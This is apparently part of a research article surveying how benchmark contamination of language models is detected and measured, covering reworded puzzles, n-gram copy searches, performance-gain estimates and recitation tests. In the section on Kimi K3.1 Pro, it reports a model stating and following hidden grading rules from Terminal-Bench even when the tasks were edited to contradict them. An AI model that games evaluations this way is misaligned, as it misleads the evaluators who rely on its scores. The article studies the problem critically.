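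All three changes are small enough to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 4 points. The researchers also acknowledge that an instruction may not stop a model from reasoning. The direction of the results fits earlier findings that ReClor's answer options contain clues to the correct answer, but this experiment adds little evidence for them.

### Rewording puzzles that no model has seen

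Models often score differently on the original and altered versions of a question even when they have seen neither, so a drop on altered questions is not by itself strong evidence of memorisation. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tested this with puzzles that a program generates from scratch.

Each puzzle describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. For every puzzle, the program generates a second version with the same answer, in which some statements read the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy") and the order of names and statements changes. It can also replace "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of". The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 1,800 puzzles, where guessing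 would score about 50%.

| Model | Front/behind, original | Front/behind, reworded | Left/right, original | Left/right, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 94.1 | 87.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 70.0 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 81.4 | 72.9 | 86.2 | 83.3 |

GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4, lost 22 points when the puzzles used "left" and "right" instead of "front" and "behind", although the logic was identical. The program had just created the puzzles, so memorised answers can't explain the loss. Part of it came from a bias towards "yes". GPT-4.1 gave that answer on 78% of the left/right puzzles, but "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen, a Chinese model, did better with left and right.

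This weakens the case that a drop on altered exam questions is a sign of contamination. A model can be sensitive to wording even on questions it has never seen. A better test would make the same change to LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22. If GPT-4's score fell 10 points on both, sensitivity to wording would be enough to explain the drop. A much larger drop on LogiQA 2.0 would suggest that GPT-4 remembered questions from it.

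A model's average score can also stay about the same when many of its individual answers change. GPT-5 mini scored 70% and 72% on the two front/behind versions, but in a third of the pairs it got one version right and the other wrong. Changes from wrong to right offset many of the changes from right to wrong. Researchers who publish only the two averages would miss this.

The puzzles are a narrow test of reasoning. As Jiang and Zhai themselves point out, the person at the front never appears behind anyone, so a solver can answer from a single statement without following the whole chain. Errors on long lines may therefore come from trouble finding the relevant statement among a thousand others.

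GPT-5.4 made far fewer errors when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning turned off, it scored 77.1% on the original puzzles and 82.6% on the reworded ones. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 99.9% and 99.4%. In a separate test with 2,048 people in the line, it still scored 94% on the originals but only 65% on the reworded puzzles. That test also changed how the program presented the statements, so length alone may not explain the lower scores.

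Models are similarly inconsistent on other kinds of logic problems. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that even strong models often give different answers to logically equivalent versions of a problem. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), researchers translated problems into symbols, edited operators such as "and" and "or", and translated them back. Models often failed to account for the change, regardless of model size.

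Current models are far more reliable on easy problems, though still not perfect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts, arranged in groups of four related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group. Random errors would produce much of that gap, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four prompts in a row right only 89% of the time. Most of the remaining errors were in reading images, not in logic.

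### Altered coding tasks

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which applies the method to software engineering. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, and changed either the requirements or the code the model starts from. A new requirement might be that all filenames be in lower case. They also updated the reference solutions and the automatic tests that decide whether a program works.

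*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers see these drops as a sign that developers may have tuned their models too closely to particular benchmarks, for example by training them on similar tasks.

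This design avoids the main fault of the "none of the other options" test, because a model can't pass by always giving the same response. But with only 89 tasks, the margin of error is about 13 points for DeepSeek and 12 for Kimi if each task counts as a single observation. The true margins are probably smaller, since both models attempted the same tasks several times.

The altered tasks may also be harder, because an extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong even if it has never seen the original. Qin and colleagues report no scores from human programmers or from a model that could not have seen DeepSWE. They have separate evidence that Kimi had learned hidden grading rules from another coding benchmark, yet Kimi lost only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek on MaxxBench. A useful control would be to write new tasks of the same kind, alter them in the same way, and see whether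 the models' scores fall as much.

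## Searching training data for copies of test questions, and what the copies add to a score

Altering a question is an indirect way to find out whether a model remembers it. Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions, then compare the model's accuracy on the questions it contains with its accuracy on the rest. The result depends on what counts as a copy, and on whether the copied questions were easier or harder than the others to begin with.

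### How a search for copies works

Most searches look for identical stretches of text. OpenAI described a widely used version in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced its earlier model GPT-3. A program converts the test question and the training text to lower case and removes the punctuation. It then searches the training text for every run of 13 consecutive words (a 13-gram) in the question, and flags the question if it finds even one. It flags a question of fewer than 13 words only if the whole question matches.

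Other developers use different rules. For its PaLM model, Google flagged a question if 70% of its 8-word sequences appeared in the training data, according to *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023). For GPT-4, OpenAI removed everything except letters and digits, took three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data.

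A search can also give each question a contamination score between 0 and 1, and the user then chooses the threshold above which it counts as contaminated. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compare several such scores in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. One is the share of the question's tokens that lie in matching runs of at least eight tokens. Another, which they introduce, counts only the longest single match, so that short phrases from unrelated documents don't add up to a high score.

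These rules can give different results for the same text. Suppose a model's training data contain the earlier 22-word passage about the number 9 bus, but with "gallery" in place of "museum" both times. The table shows the result of each rule, with words counted instead of tokens for simplicity.

| Rule | Result | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Any run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 0 of 10 runs match | No |
| Any of three 50-character strings (GPT-4) | No string can match | No |
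| 70% of 8-word runs (PaLM) | 6 of 15 runs match (40%) | No |
| Share of words in matching 8-word runs | 20 of 22 words (91%) | If the threshold is below 0.91 |
| Longest match as a share of the passage | 11 of 22 words (50%) | If the threshold is below 0.5 |

Every 13-word run and every 50-character string in the passage includes the first "museum". Changing that word therefore hides a copy from a search for either, even though any reader would recognise it.

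### What OpenAI found in GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's search flagged 39 of the 100 multiple-choice questions in the LSAT it used, 35% of the quantitative questions in the GRE (a graduate admission test), and none in the bar exam. GPT-4 did worse on the LSAT questions that were apparently in its training data, answering 25 of the 39 correctly (64%), compared with 51 of the other 61 (84%). For the version of GPT-4 that reads only text, leaving out the flagged questions raised the estimated LSAT result from about the 83rd percentile of test-takers to the 95th.

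The opposite happened on an English literature exam, where GPT-4 scored 76% on flagged questions and 60% on the rest, though only ten questions were unflagged. Across all the exams, removing flagged questions lowered the score about as often as it raised it. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the results.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. GPT-4 scored about 20 points lower on the flagged LSAT questions than on the unflagged ones. Earlier exposure is very unlikely to have lowered its score that much, so the flagged questions were probably harder, unless the gap is largely due to chance (its 95% interval runs from 2 to 37 points). They may have been harder because several LSAT questions can share a passage, so one match can flag a whole group, and the logic games that GPT-4 did poorly on come in such groups. If the flagged questions were harder,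 GPT-4 might have scored 50% on them without any exposure and 64% with it, and comparing them with unflagged questions would not reveal that 14-point gain.

OpenAI acknowledges other weaknesses in its search. It checked only the text of the questions, not the answers, so the search couldn't show whether the training data also contained the solutions. The search would also miss a copy with small changes. OpenAI searched only the pre-training data because it thought the much smaller RLHF dataset was unlikely to contain any particular question.

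The LSAT result suggests that GPT-4's training text included LSAT material. This makes it more likely that the text also included some questions from ReClor and AR-LSAT, which the April 2023 study used. OpenAI did not report searching for questions from ReClor, AR-LSAT or LogiQA.

### Estimated performance gain

Once a search has flagged some questions, the usual way to measure their effect is the estimated performance gain (EPG), which Madaan and colleagues used on the NLI benchmarks. For a threshold t, the formula is:

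EPG(t) = accuracy on the whole test − accuracy on the questions with a contamination score of t or less

The questions that score t or less form the "clean" part of the test. Subtracting the accuracy on the clean part from the accuracy on the whole test, instead of from the accuracy on flagged questions, takes account of how many questions the search flagged. Two copied questions in a test of a thousand can't produce a large gain, even if the model gets both right.

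In the following invented example, a model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly, or 65%.

| Contamination score | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.6 | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Above 0.6 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

With a threshold of 0, the clean part is the 400 questions without any match. The model scores 60% on them, so the estimated gain is 5 points. Raising the threshold to 0.2 adds the 300 questions with slight matches to the clean part. The clean score becomes 390 out of 700, or 55.7%, and the estimated gain rises to 9.3 points. At a threshold of 0.6, the clean score is 560 out of 900, or 62.2%, and the estimated gain falls to 2.8 points.

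The lowest threshold is misleading because slight matches mostly occur by chance. Long questions contain more phrases that could match something. They may also be harder, in which case removing them makes the clean part too easy. The highest threshold leaves 200 partly copied questions in the clean part.

Singh and colleagues choose the threshold at which the gain is largest relative to its standard error. They calculate z = EPG / (σ/√N), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions and N is the number of clean questions. In the example, z is 2.1, 5.2 and 1.7 for the three thresholds, so they would pick 0.2 and report a gain of 9.3 points. This method tends to overstate the gain somewhat, because choosing the largest z from many thresholds also favors chance differences.

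Singh and colleagues applied the method to 13 benchmarks and seven openly available models from two families, Llama 1 and Pythia. They estimate that copies in the training data raised the score of the largest Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, by about 18 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Developers had usually reported negligible effects. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to poorly chosen search rules, which miss real copies or flag harmless matches. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, shortening the required match from ten tokens to eight doubled the share of questions with any match, from 34% to 68%, and raised the estimated gain.

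A large estimated gain can have causes other than memorisation. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean questions than on the whole test, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The GPT-3 team suspected that the flagged questions were easier because the crowd workers who wrote the test had copied them from web pages. Singh and colleagues' PIQA results also fit this explanation, since the gain did not grow with the size of the Llama models. The gain did grow with model size on the mathematics benchmark MATH and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Larger models generally memorise more, so those results are better evidence that the copies themselves raised the scores.

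### False alarms and missed copies

Many tests take their passages from public texts, which are likely to be in the training data even if the questions are not. The GPT-3 search flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading comprehension benchmarks, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. In every match the GPT-3 team inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer. The model could have gained background knowledge from such a text, but it couldn't have memorised the answer. Madaan and colleagues suspected that the matches in several NLI benchmarks were also of source text without the questions and answers.

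Answer options can also cause false alarms. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions that both ask whether each of two statements is true. Both questions list the same four combinations of "true" and "false" in the same order, so a search for shared runs of words can match them.

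A more informative search separates questions that appear alone from those that appear with their answers. Li and colleagues did this for six multiple-choice benchmarks. They searched the web for each question together with its correct answer, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used to train language models.

Of the questions checked from C-Eval, a benchmark based on Chinese exams, 45.8% were online, including 40.6% that appeared with the answer. Only 1.1% were online for Winogrande, whose questions were written from scratch. LogiQA also comes from Chinese exams, so its share is probably closer to C-Eval's. Some models were up to 14% more accurate on the C-Eval questions found online, but on MMLU there was little difference, although 29% of its questions were online.

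Searches for identical text also miss paraphrases. To show how much this matters, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword each test question until the search no longer flagged it. One question in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs per day. The reworded version says she "consumes three of them for her morning meal" instead of eating three for breakfast, but keeps the same numbers and solution.

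The researchers then trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the reworded questions and tested it on the originals. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% and 92.0% on the same tests. Training Llama 2 on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised its score on the English test to 80.9%.

The translation result is the most relevant to GPT-4's score on LogiQA 2.0, because it suggests that GPT-4 could have benefited from seeing the Chinese originals. It doesn't show how large that benefit would be, because Yang and colleagues trained their models only on the test questions and went through them 16 times. A question that appears once or twice among billions of documents would have a far weaker effect.

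Their experiment also exposes a weakness in tests that use altered questions. If a model trained on paraphrases can answer the original questions, a model trained on the originals may be able to answer paraphrases. So a model may have seen the test even if its score doesn't drop when the questions are reworded.

### Semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its model Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all the data from later stages of training, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then used a language model to check whether the training texts closest to each test item posed the same problem.

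They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. Among puzzles with grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

The copies had a surprisingly small effect, given that they covered half the test. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. The model still failed two-thirds of the puzzles, so contamination on this scale makes a score untrustworthy but not necessarily high.

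Semantic duplicates were much more common than exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one for every task in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python programs, and for 76% of the tasks in CodeForces, a set of problems from programming competitions. They then tried the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data. The best single filter was the 50-character rule OpenAI used for GPT-4, which removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

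These low rates partly reflect the broad definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs sorted by type, the training item posed a different problem that the same algorithm solves. A search for shared wording could not be expected to find such pairs. Only 10% of the sorted CodeForces pairs and 19% of the sorted MBPP pairs were ordinary paraphrases in the same language.

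To measure how duplicates affect a score, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a related benchmark that was not part of the training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark and training material | Before | Half used in training | Other half | Control, before and after |
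|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

The effect is clearest on MuSR, whose questions are long murder mysteries with two suspects. The score rose by about 20 points, both on stories the model had seen and on stories it had not. Training on non-duplicate texts with the most similar embeddings barely changed the score, so a similar topic was not enough. But a program generated all the MuSR stories from the same kind of logical outline. A model can learn how these mysteries work from 125 examples, and exam questions written by many people over many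 years probably have much less in common.

The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one combination of changes lowered the score by almost 9 points. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had also been in Olmo 3's earlier training data. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the tasks the model had trained on.

The claim that the gains are shallow depends on the controls, and two of the three are weak. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% where guessing would give about 24%, so it may have been too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval is a much better control for MBPP, because both require writing short Python programs and the model scored well above zero on it. After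 training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model's HumanEval score rose by 12 points, so the gain did extend to a related benchmark in the best-controlled comparison.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. From their search for MBPP duplicates, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They made four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories and mixed these 500 items into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 stories than the same models did after training without duplicates.

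The 500 duplicates together made up 5% of the training examples, which is more than "4 in 10,000" suggests because that rate applies to each test item separately. The rate also comes from simple programming tasks, which are common online, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR. For Olmo 3, more than half of the 11-point difference arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth pass and the tenth. The results for the Qwen models are more convincing, since their scores rose with or without duplicates and rose more with them.

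### Adding a test to the training data on purpose

Finding copies of a test in existing training data doesn't show what the model would have scored without them. Researchers can measure that by training the same model with and without the test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* for MATH, whose 5,000 test problems require a written solution instead of a multiple-choice answer. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test added to the training text.

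With ten or fewer copies of the test in their training data, the models solved hardly any more problems than without contamination. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies would be about 2% of the training text, by a rough calculation from the size of the test and the 20 training tokens per parameter.

The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Models with up to 316 copies in their training data solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems and none of those with new numbers. They had memorised the solutions word for word and learned no mathematics from them.

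This seems to conflict with the results for Llama 2 and Olmo 3, where the benefit carried over to different wording or to new questions. The most likely reason is model size. The largest model here has about a twentieth of Olmo 3's parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems to begin with, so it had no skills that training on the copies could improve. GPT-4 is much more like the larger models in this respect.

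Contamination affected the models' predictions well before it affected their answers. The researchers measured loss, which is lower the more probable a model finds each successive token of the official solutions. They described it with the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

where C is the amount of computation used in training and R is the number of copies. C₀ and α set how quickly the loss falls as computation increases. E is the level it would approach with unlimited computation. E was 3.594 without copies and 0.0347 with 316. These values correspond to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 3% and 97%.

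Even one copy of the test gave almost all the models a loss below 3.594. If the formula holds for any amount of computation, one copy lowered the loss more than unlimited computation on clean data would. Extending the formula that far is a big assumption, because the curve was fitted to five small models. The lower loss also didn't yet produce more correct answers.

Long solutions are harder to recite because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized text. A model with a 99% chance of reproducing each token will recite 100 tokens without error 37% of the time, but 400 tokens only 2% of the time. Scores therefore depend heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

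Tests that require long written answers are thus somewhat less vulnerable to memorisation than multiple-choice tests. In the April 2023 study, GPT-4 had to produce only one letter per question, so it could have benefited from a faint memory of the right option even if it couldn't have recited an explanation.

### Correcting a score with planted questions

Developers could also add a few test questions to the training data to correct the final score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose adding randomly chosen questions a known number of times. After training, the developer knows which of these questions the model was trained on, and can learn from them how training on a question affects the model's answer to it.

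The method estimates two probabilities for each question i. The first, cᵢ, is the probability that the question was in the training data. The method estimates it from the probability the model assigns to the question's text, using the planted questions to convert one into the other. The second, qᵢ, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen the question, estimated with the help of another language model. The actual result, yᵢ, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

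Wei and colleagues compare four ways of calculating the score on a test of n questions. They tested these methods on the Hubble models, which are pairs of language models with 8 billion parameters. The two models in each pair were trained the same way, except that one model's training data also included test questions, each appearing between 1 and 256 times. The other model's score served as the correct score. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 questions from MMLU, 30% of them contaminated, and measured each method's typical error in percentage points.

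| Method | Formula | Light contamination | Heavy contamination | Heavy, easy questions only | Heavy, hard questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Σyᵢ / n | 1.8 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Give less weight to questions probably seen | Σ(1 − cᵢ)yᵢ / Σ(1 − cᵢ) | 1.7 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Replace every result with a prediction | Σqᵢ / n | 3.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combine both | Σ[cᵢqᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)yᵢ] / n | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

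Suppose the model answers a question correctly, there is an 80% chance it saw the question in training, and it would have had a 40% chance of getting it right without seeing it. The combined method then counts the question as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.52 of a correct answer.

When heavy contamination affects questions at random, the combined method cuts the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. It does much worse when contamination falls mainly on easy or hard questions. If the model has seen only easy questions, which it would mostly have got right anyway, the uncorrected score is almost exact and every correction makes it less accurate. If it has seen only hard ones, removing them leaves a test that is too easy. GPT-4 did worse on the flagged LSAT questions, which suggests that contamination in real exams may well be related to difficulty.

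Ten planted questions are enough to calibrate the estimate of whether the model has seen a question, at least when contamination is heavy. Passages from Wikipedia often work nearly as well as test questions. Predicting how the model would have answered if it hadn't seen the question takes several hundred questions. The method has so far been tested only on exact copies, so its accuracy for paraphrases and translations is unknown. It also can't reliably detect a question that the model saw just once, although a single exposure distorts the score very little.

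### Why outsiders cannot apply these methods to GPT-4

Every search described here needs the training data or a good substitute, and OpenAI has never released GPT-4's training data. Without a list of questions flagged by such a search, nobody can calculate an estimated performance gain for LogiQA 2.0. Outsiders also can't retrain GPT-4 without the suspect questions, and they can't plant questions in its training data, because that has to be done before training starts.

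A search of Common Crawl like the one by Li and colleagues could show how many LogiQA questions were online with their answers before September 2021, but not which of those pages OpenAI used. Only OpenAI could show that, by searching its training data for the Chinese and English text of LogiQA 2.0 and LogiQA22 and publishing the matches with GPT-4's result on each question.

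## Detecting contamination when the training data are closed

Without GPT-4's training data, outsiders can only look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. The tests they can run depend on their access to the model, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, researchers have the model itself, including its weights. With grey-box access, they see the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and with black-box access, they see only the text it writes. The survey classifies GPT-4 as black-box, which rules out any test that relies on these probabilities.

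### Completing a test question

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, give a model the first part of a test question and check whether it writes the rest. Sainz and colleagues propose a similar measure for whole benchmarks. They define the degree of contamination as the share of test items that are extractable, meaning that the model writes out the item when given the items just before it in the published dataset. They also report that ChatGPT could write out parts of CoNLL-2003, a benchmark for finding names in text.

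Recall of this kind helped discredit SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that OpenAI's audit found leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions without searching for them.

A correct completion is weak evidence of contamination if the rest of the question is easy to guess. A model given "Every bus that stops at the harbour also stops at the museum. The number 9 bus does not stop at the" can add "museum" without having seen the question in training. It is better evidence if the model reproduces unusual names, arbitrary numbers or misprints.

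A failed completion is also hard to interpret. Sainz and colleagues leave open whether a model that can't reproduce a test was trained on it, and speculate that such a model might gain no advantage from the exposure. This seems too optimistic for multiple-choice tests, where the exposure might help a model pick the right option even if it can't reproduce the question.

### Base models that recite test questions

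*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, avoided guessable completions by giving the model no part of the questions it might reproduce. The study tested four publicly available base models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained three to eight solved examples and one test question, and the model could keep writing after its answer, up to a fixed length. Base models tend to continue a text in the same format, so they produced more questions, which the researchers compared with the rest of the test.

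An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the whole question, either all its options or its passage, and the official answer together. Differences in capitalization and spacing were allowed, but paraphrases did not count. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote 15 more, and 14 of them matched test items completely. The Baidu and Xiaomi models both reproduced the misprint "examble" from the programming benchmark HumanEval.

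The table gives the percentage of test items that each model leaked, then its average score on all 20 benchmarks. The last row gives what the researchers call the Anti-Hack score, which is the average with every leaked item marked wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, leaked | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
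| OpenBookQA, leaked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K, leaked | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main, leaked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU, leaked | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| AGIEval in English, leaked | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Anti-Hack average | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE has the highest ordinary average of the four models and the lowest Anti-Hack average. It also reproduced many complete questions and answers, which is very hard to explain unless it was trained on them.

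However, the Anti-Hack score is a poor measure of what ERNIE can do, because the model could have solved many of the leaked items without the leak. The published figures allow a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, ERNIE solved about 92% of the problems it had recited and between 86% and 87% of the others. Marking the leaked items wrong lowers its score by 74 points, but its full score of 91% is only about 5 points above its score on the problems it did not recite.

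On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ERNIE answered 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the others, so the estimated performance gain is 9 points. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on all of GPQA, so ERNIE looks about as good as they are once the recited questions are excluded. The true gain could be larger, since ERNIE may also have trained on questions it did not recite.

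The matching rule can flag items that a model has never seen. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that reads one sentence can write the other without having seen it. The rule flags 12% to 15% of this test as leaked for each of the four models. Qin and colleagues warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage, but they still mark the items wrong in the Anti-Hack average. Those items account for about a third of the small losses of the DeepSeek and Tencent models.

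HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the matching solution. The 6.1% figure alone would make HumanEval+ look almost uncontaminated.

The result most relevant to logic tests is for AGIEval, a collection of exam questions that includes parts of the LSAT. The models reproduced between 0.9% and 3.8% of its English questions. The rest could still have been in the training data, and Qin and colleagues say that even a result of zero would not rule that out.

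This method is difficult to apply to GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to answer a user and then stop, while the November 2026 study relied on models that continue any text and on software that kept them from stopping.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model can also reveal its exposure to a test by using information that the question does not give. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker looked for this in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks in which hidden tests check the model's work. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, the newer model still followed the hidden rule.

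Qin and colleagues repeated the search with one attempt per task. While solving the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro output apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 and Kimi K3 in 1. The researchers also wrote the start of each model's reasoning to make it list the instructions it had been given. Kimi K3.1 Pro then listed apparent hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 in 6.

An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, and a model may be able to guess some of these rules. In a task about harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test enforces, but music textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices. The edited tasks are better evidence, because a model that was only making sensible guesses should have followed the new instructions.

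### Recognising the original among paraphrases

Recognising a text is usually easier than reciting it. The Data Contamination Quiz, another test by Golchin and Surdeanu, gives a model a test item and several reworded versions and has it choose one. A model that was trained on the item should choose the original more often than it would by chance.

Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) gave this quiz to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 in *MEGAVERSE*. For each item, the model wrote three variations and then chose between them and the original, which always came last. They used 100 items per language from each of five multilingual datasets, including XNLI, the multilingual counterpart of MNLI.

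They measured the result with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Suppose a model picks the original 70 times out of 100. With four options, chance would give 25, so κ is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.60. But if the original is always the last option, and the model would choose that option 40% of the time whatever it contained, the expected share is 0.40 and κ falls to 0.50. Ahuja and colleagues adjusted their calculation for this position bias.

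They concluded that four of the five datasets, including XNLI but not UDPOS (a test of labelling parts of speech), were highly contaminated, and that the signs were stronger for GPT-4 than for PaLM 2. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that GPT-4 was exposed to a natural language inference test, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised its scores.

A model may also pick the original because a person wrote it, while the alternatives are machine paraphrases that may be clumsy or slightly wrong. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that poor paraphrases explain why the results varied so much between languages. Running the quiz on sentences written after the cutoff would have shown how often GPT-4 picks an original it cannot have seen.

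Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tried a more careful version on seven recent models in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They had GPT-4.1 write four variations of each item by replacing words with synonyms. They first gave the models a quiz with only these variations and the option "none of these", to find the positions the models tended to avoid, and then placed the original in those positions. Random guessing would pick the original 20% of the time. On average, the models picked it 32.6% of the time on PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same, and 30.9% on the mathematics test MGSM. On the other six datasets, the averages were between 14.7% and 21.7%.

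The quiz also has a serious flaw. Its prompt names the dataset each item comes from, and that name can affect the result. The English parts of MGSM and AfriMGSM contain the same 100 problems from GSM8K, yet changing only the dataset's name in the prompt changed the recognition rate by 1 to 23 points, depending on the model. Exposure to the problems cannot explain this difference, since both datasets share them.

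Another weakness of the quiz is that even a model that has memorised the original will struggle to pick it out if the paraphrases are nearly identical to it. When paraphrasing one Amharic dataset, GPT-4.1 changed only 5.8% of the text on average, compared with 48.1% for an English one. Low recognition in less common languages may therefore be due more to the similarity of the paraphrases than to what was in the training data.

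### Guessing a missing wrong option

Deng and colleagues devised a test in which the researcher hides one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Anyone who understands the question can work out the right answer, but the exact wording of a wrong option is much harder to guess.

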